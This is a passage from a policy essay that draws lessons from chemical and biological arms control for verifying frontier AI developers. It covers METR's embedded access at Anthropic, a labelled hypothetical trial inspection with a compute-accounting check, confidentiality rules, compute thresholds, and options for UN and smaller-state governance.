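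One American chemical industry association had to find a position that its 175 member companies could accept. There are only a few leading AI developers, which makes consultation quicker, but each can speak for itself and is large enough for its refusal to matter. The Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* calls a unified private sector a flawed premise of AI governance. Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, likewise found American companies "far from monolithic", although they broadly favoured light regulation. If the UN hears only from the largest developers, it will miss the firms that adapt and use their models, much as the Canberra conference missed many small chemical plants.

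AI also changes too fast for a single round of consultation. The Scientific Panel had to add a brief on a new incident about two months after its first report. Governments can update the drug convention, though slowly, by voting to add new chemicals to its lists. An AI agreement could similarly keep its main duties in a fixed text and its test methods in an annex that experts revise. Companies would need to advise on every revision, which would give them repeated chances to weaken the tests.

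### Rehearsing access at a volunteer's site

The chemical negotiators could draw on trial inspections, while the United States rejected the biological protocol without holding the trials that Congress had asked for. Trials are biased, though, because a company that volunteers probably has less to hide than one that refuses.

Anthropic has already started something similar outside the UN. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six of them got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over more than eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of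 two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and review internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

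Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what was removed.

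Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are strong objections to treating METR as a supervisor, but they matter less for a rehearsal, which is meant to show what a procedure can detect and what it exposes.

Inside access is especially important in AI because developers don't release some of their strongest models, so tests of public models can miss them. Most outside evaluators get much less access than METR did. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with one Anthropic model. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With "black-box" access,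 evaluators can only question the model and read its output. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access lets evaluators see all of them and retrain the model.

### Illustration: a trial evaluation at an AI developer

This example is invented, including its numbers. It follows the trial inspections of chemical plants.

Suppose a developer volunteers, and its government sends six evaluators from the national AI safety institute for 20 working days. The developer first declares in writing that its strongest model, which is unreleased, broke into 3 of 20 practice computer networks in the company's own tests, and that the company has trained no stronger model. As in West Germany in 1989, the trial tests the procedure more than the company. The evaluators have to find out whether outsiders can tell if such a declaration is true.

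To measure how well the procedure works, the developer and an official outside the team could plant an error in the declaration, such as leaving out one large training run, and put the correct version in a sealed envelope. The evaluators would know that there might be an error, but not what it was.

The team gets grey-box access. It can query the model with its safety filters off, read the model's reasoning, repeat the company's 20 tests and run 10 new ones on a closed network. It can also interview engineers. The team works on company machines in a supervised room, with a daily limit on queries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends such "clean rooms" for technical information. It cites Apollo Research's limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models as a precedent for limits on time and queries.

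The developer can shield unrelated secrets if it offers other evidence:

| What the developer shields | What it offers instead |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | A digital fingerprint of the file at the start and end, to show that nobody has swapped the model |
| Training data | Searches that the evaluators choose and company staff run in front of them |
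| Training methods | A list of training runs with their dates and computing power |
| Customers' data | The total computing power used to serve customers |

Evaluators can use the list of training runs and the customer total for a check like the stock balance at a thiodiglycol plant. If the company has 100,000 chips, it has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day period. Its records show 5 million used by customers, 2.5 million by declared training runs and 0.9 million by small experiments. That leaves 0.6 million, or about 7 percent, unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle, but if the declared model took 1.2 million chip-days to train, the remainder would be enough for an undeclared run half that size. The evaluators would ask for maintenance logs or electricity records.

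The evaluators write the report. The developer may remove secrets from it, but must keep the findings and list what it removed. The government then sends the public version to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, as Australia sent its trial reports to the Conference on Disarmament. Both bodies can receive a document without a mandate to inspect companies, but they must stay out of military matters, so the trial would have to concern something like criminal hacking.

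The trial would count as a failure if:

- the evaluators missed the planted error
- they could not confirm that they had tested the declared model
- shielding left either statement unresolved and the substitute evidence did not help
- a second team with the same access reached a different conclusion
- a protected secret leaked.

A failure could still be useful. For instance, if the team missed the hidden training run, negotiators would know they needed more detailed computing records before relying on such records in an agreement. A success would support the method only for one willing company and one kind of danger.

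### Protecting secrets by written rule

Written confidentiality rules helped reassure chemical manufacturers but didn't win over American drug companies. Wasil and colleagues give two different reasons why the United States rejected the biological protocol. In their case study, they write that it doubted the measures would catch violators, but in their lessons they cite concern about proprietary information. The difference matters for AI because better confidentiality rules can reduce a company's fear of losing secrets but won't persuade a government that doubts that inspections would catch violators.

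An AI model's weights are more like a drug company's microbial strain than a chemical process, because anyone who copies them has the finished model and can run it on any suitable computers. A rival who learns about a chemical process still has to build a plant. Some leaks could also help criminals. Anthropic says it withholds some information because malicious actors could use it and some because it is commercially sensitive. A written rule could set different terms for each kind, such as keeping attack details secret indefinitely and releasing commercial figures after two years.

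An AI rule would also need something like the chemical treaty's duty to address inspectors' concerns another way when information is withheld. Otherwise, a company could avoid any difficult question by redacting the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

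Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards such as temporary accounts, escorts and on-site reading rooms from other industries. They also warn that evaluators who work with several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The Scientific Panel would face the same risk because it has members from competing companies.

### Deciding what to count

A chemical company can look up how many tonnes of thiodiglycol it can make before it must file a declaration, but AI developers have no comparable threshold for when a model is dangerous.

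Many proposals for governing AI focus on computing power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains that large clusters of chips are easier to trace than data, algorithms and models, which people can easily share. It adds that some clusters are not a security concern, such as those of 100 to 300 advanced chips that several American universities have for research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the OPCW's control of chemical precursors as a strong analogy for controlling computing power, but warns that every such comparison has significant limits.

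Some proposals go much further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would combine chip monitoring with records of cloud customers, data centre audits and challenge inspections. Governments might be as reluctant to request these inspections as they have been under the chemical treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities.

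Computing power may also be a poor guide to danger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take a quarter of that in two years, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover models of that ability.

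OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in its first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. So two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities.

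Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to disclose what they use their chips for and an independent auditor to check the figures. They would also cap work on making models more capable, which takes up 64 percent of the company's computing power in their example. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, warn that companies might relabel their research to escape such a cap. They would rather count some work that does not speed up progress than miss work that does.

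AI models are also harder to track than chemicals because they can be copied. When a manufacturer sells a tonne of thiodiglycol, its stock falls by a tonne, so inspectors can compare the sale with what remains. When a developer shares a model, the developer and every recipient have a copy. Once the weights are public, inspectors can learn little from the developer about who might misuse the model. Computing records can help officials choose which developers to examine, but evaluators still have to test what the models can do.

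### Giving companies a reason to want an agreement

The chemical treaty's trade penalty gave American exporters a reason to support it, but drug companies faced no similar penalty. Drug precursor control is a partial counter-example, because companies have to report suspicious orders whether or not they support the system. But that requires a national authority willing and able to enforce the law.

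A trade penalty would be harder to use in AI because there are so few leading developers. A country that shut out American models would deprive its own businesses of many of the most capable ones. An incentive for developers might work better, such as an agreement among regulators to accept each other's tests. A developer that passed an evaluation in one country would then not have to repeat it in 20 others. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing beneficial uses of AI with states that join, as the IAEA and OPCW do in their own fields.

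Developers may feel they have already done enough domestically. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A UN arrangement would need to offer something more, most obviously that other countries would recognize the results.

Rivalry between states could outweigh any of these incentives. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, which made restraint easier. Governments expect much more from AI, commercially and militarily. A government that fears falling behind might discourage willing companies from joining an agreement. Weak verification would add to that fear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws parallels with the biological weapons treaty, where verification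 suffered because research was mostly dual-use, spread around the world and involved many institutions. The point about institutions fits AI less well, since a few companies build the most advanced models.

Businesses may be more willing to accept binding rules than governments assume. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere surveyed 32 private-sector actors for the Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (September 2026). A plurality, possibly fewer than half, thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for their own organisations and the public. The paper acknowledges that the sample cannot establish what the private sector as a whole thinks. A company can support accountability in general but fight a particular rule, as American drug companies did over biological inspections.

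### Separating expertise from influence

The OPCW appoints its scientific advisers as individuals, but the chemical industry's council describes itself as "represented" among them. Excluding companies with a commercial interest altogether would also have drawbacks. Many of the people who found the weakness in gene synthesis screening had a commercial interest in the field, but they also had the knowledge and software to reduce that weakness.

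Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter separation in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They would have excluded current company and government employees from the main expert committee, along with consultants who earned significant fees from either, but allowed former employees. Their proposed industry council would have met at least three times a year, commented on the draft report, and been able to add a footnote if all its members agreed. Competitors would rarely have agreed on a footnote, but readers would have known that its words came from industry. However, because so few companies train the largest models, a strict ban would have excluded many of the people who know those models best.

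*Tech at the Table* starts from a similar problem, which is that companies already take part in international AI governance without a defined structure. The paper recommends that institutions decide in advance who takes part, why, how their contributions will be used and what accountability follows. It proposes three principles.

**Role-based participation** would tie a company's access to the job it is there to do, so that economic power does not decide its influence. For example, an engineer who explains a safety test to the Scientific Panel is a technical adviser, while a colleague who wants different wording in a UN text is a lobbyist. The Panel could let the engineer check a confidential passage for errors and require the lobbyist to comment in public. Somebody would still have to stop the engineer from lobbying. Large companies could also fill most of the roles, so it would help to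 add the "explicit balance targets" suggested in the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

**Independently assessable reporting** would require companies to give information that others can check. For example, an institute can rerun a test that a company says its model passed 17 times out of 20, but it cannot assess a claim such as "We test our models thoroughly." Brookings describes an existing G7 framework under which organisations report on how they govern AI and manage its risks, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes their reports. Readers can compare these reports, but publication does not show that they are accurate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more specific measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the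 company's AI agents are overseen and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

**Structural accountability** would build consequences into the rules instead of relying on a company's goodwill. The UN's AI bodies cannot fine a developer, but if their rules allowed it, they could publish questions the developer had refused to answer or suspend it from an advisory role. This might influence a company that wanted to be heard at the UN, but it would not deter one that saw little value in being there.

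### A few states or the whole UN?

Some researchers think AI needs a looser system than a central UN body could provide. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networked and distributed governance can keep pace with AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also prefer strengthening existing institutions, because competition between states, disagreement over priorities and dysfunctional international bodies make closer cooperation difficult.

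The case for national action or a small agreement is strongest for inspections. American and Chinese institutions produced most of the notable AI models of 2025, and only governments can compel companies to admit inspectors. A few states also have power over the supply of chips. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Japan and the Netherlands, which are important suppliers of chipmaking equipment, joined American restrictions on China in 2023. But the restrictions came from rivalry with China and set no common safety rules, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earth materials.

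Smaller arrangements can stall or collapse too. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia held up changes to Wassenaar's control lists, which its 42 members decide by consensus. Russia also suspended its participation in New START, a treaty with just two parties. An AI agreement between the United States and China would avoid the need for 193 countries to agree, but it could end whenever relations between them got bad enough.

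Countries outside such an agreement would still be affected by the technology. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasted the heads of state and technology executives at the 2026 G7 meeting with the UN's Panel, whose members come from many regions. According to Brookings, the G7 did involve India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in its discussions, which included sharing information about AI incidents. Even so, a Kenyan hospital might rely on a model that foreign governments had tested without checking whether it worked safely in Swahili.

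National authorities could inspect developers, a few leading states could agree on tests and warn each other of incidents, and the UN bodies could compare the methods and publish the results for everyone else. Technical standards bodies could help make the tests compatible. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* argues that China already understands how much these bodies matter when governments can't agree on treaties. It quotes Arnaud Taddei, a Broadcom strategist who chairs a cybersecurity standards group at the UN's telecommunications agency, complaining that Western executives no longer know what the agency is.

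States could also start with a small agreement and expand it. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* found that weaker agreements had preceded all six of the arms control treaties it studied, and that states had seldom banned a weapon before anyone used it. But a stopgap can remain in place even after a treaty follows, as the Australia Group has for nearly 30 years since the chemical weapons treaty took effect.
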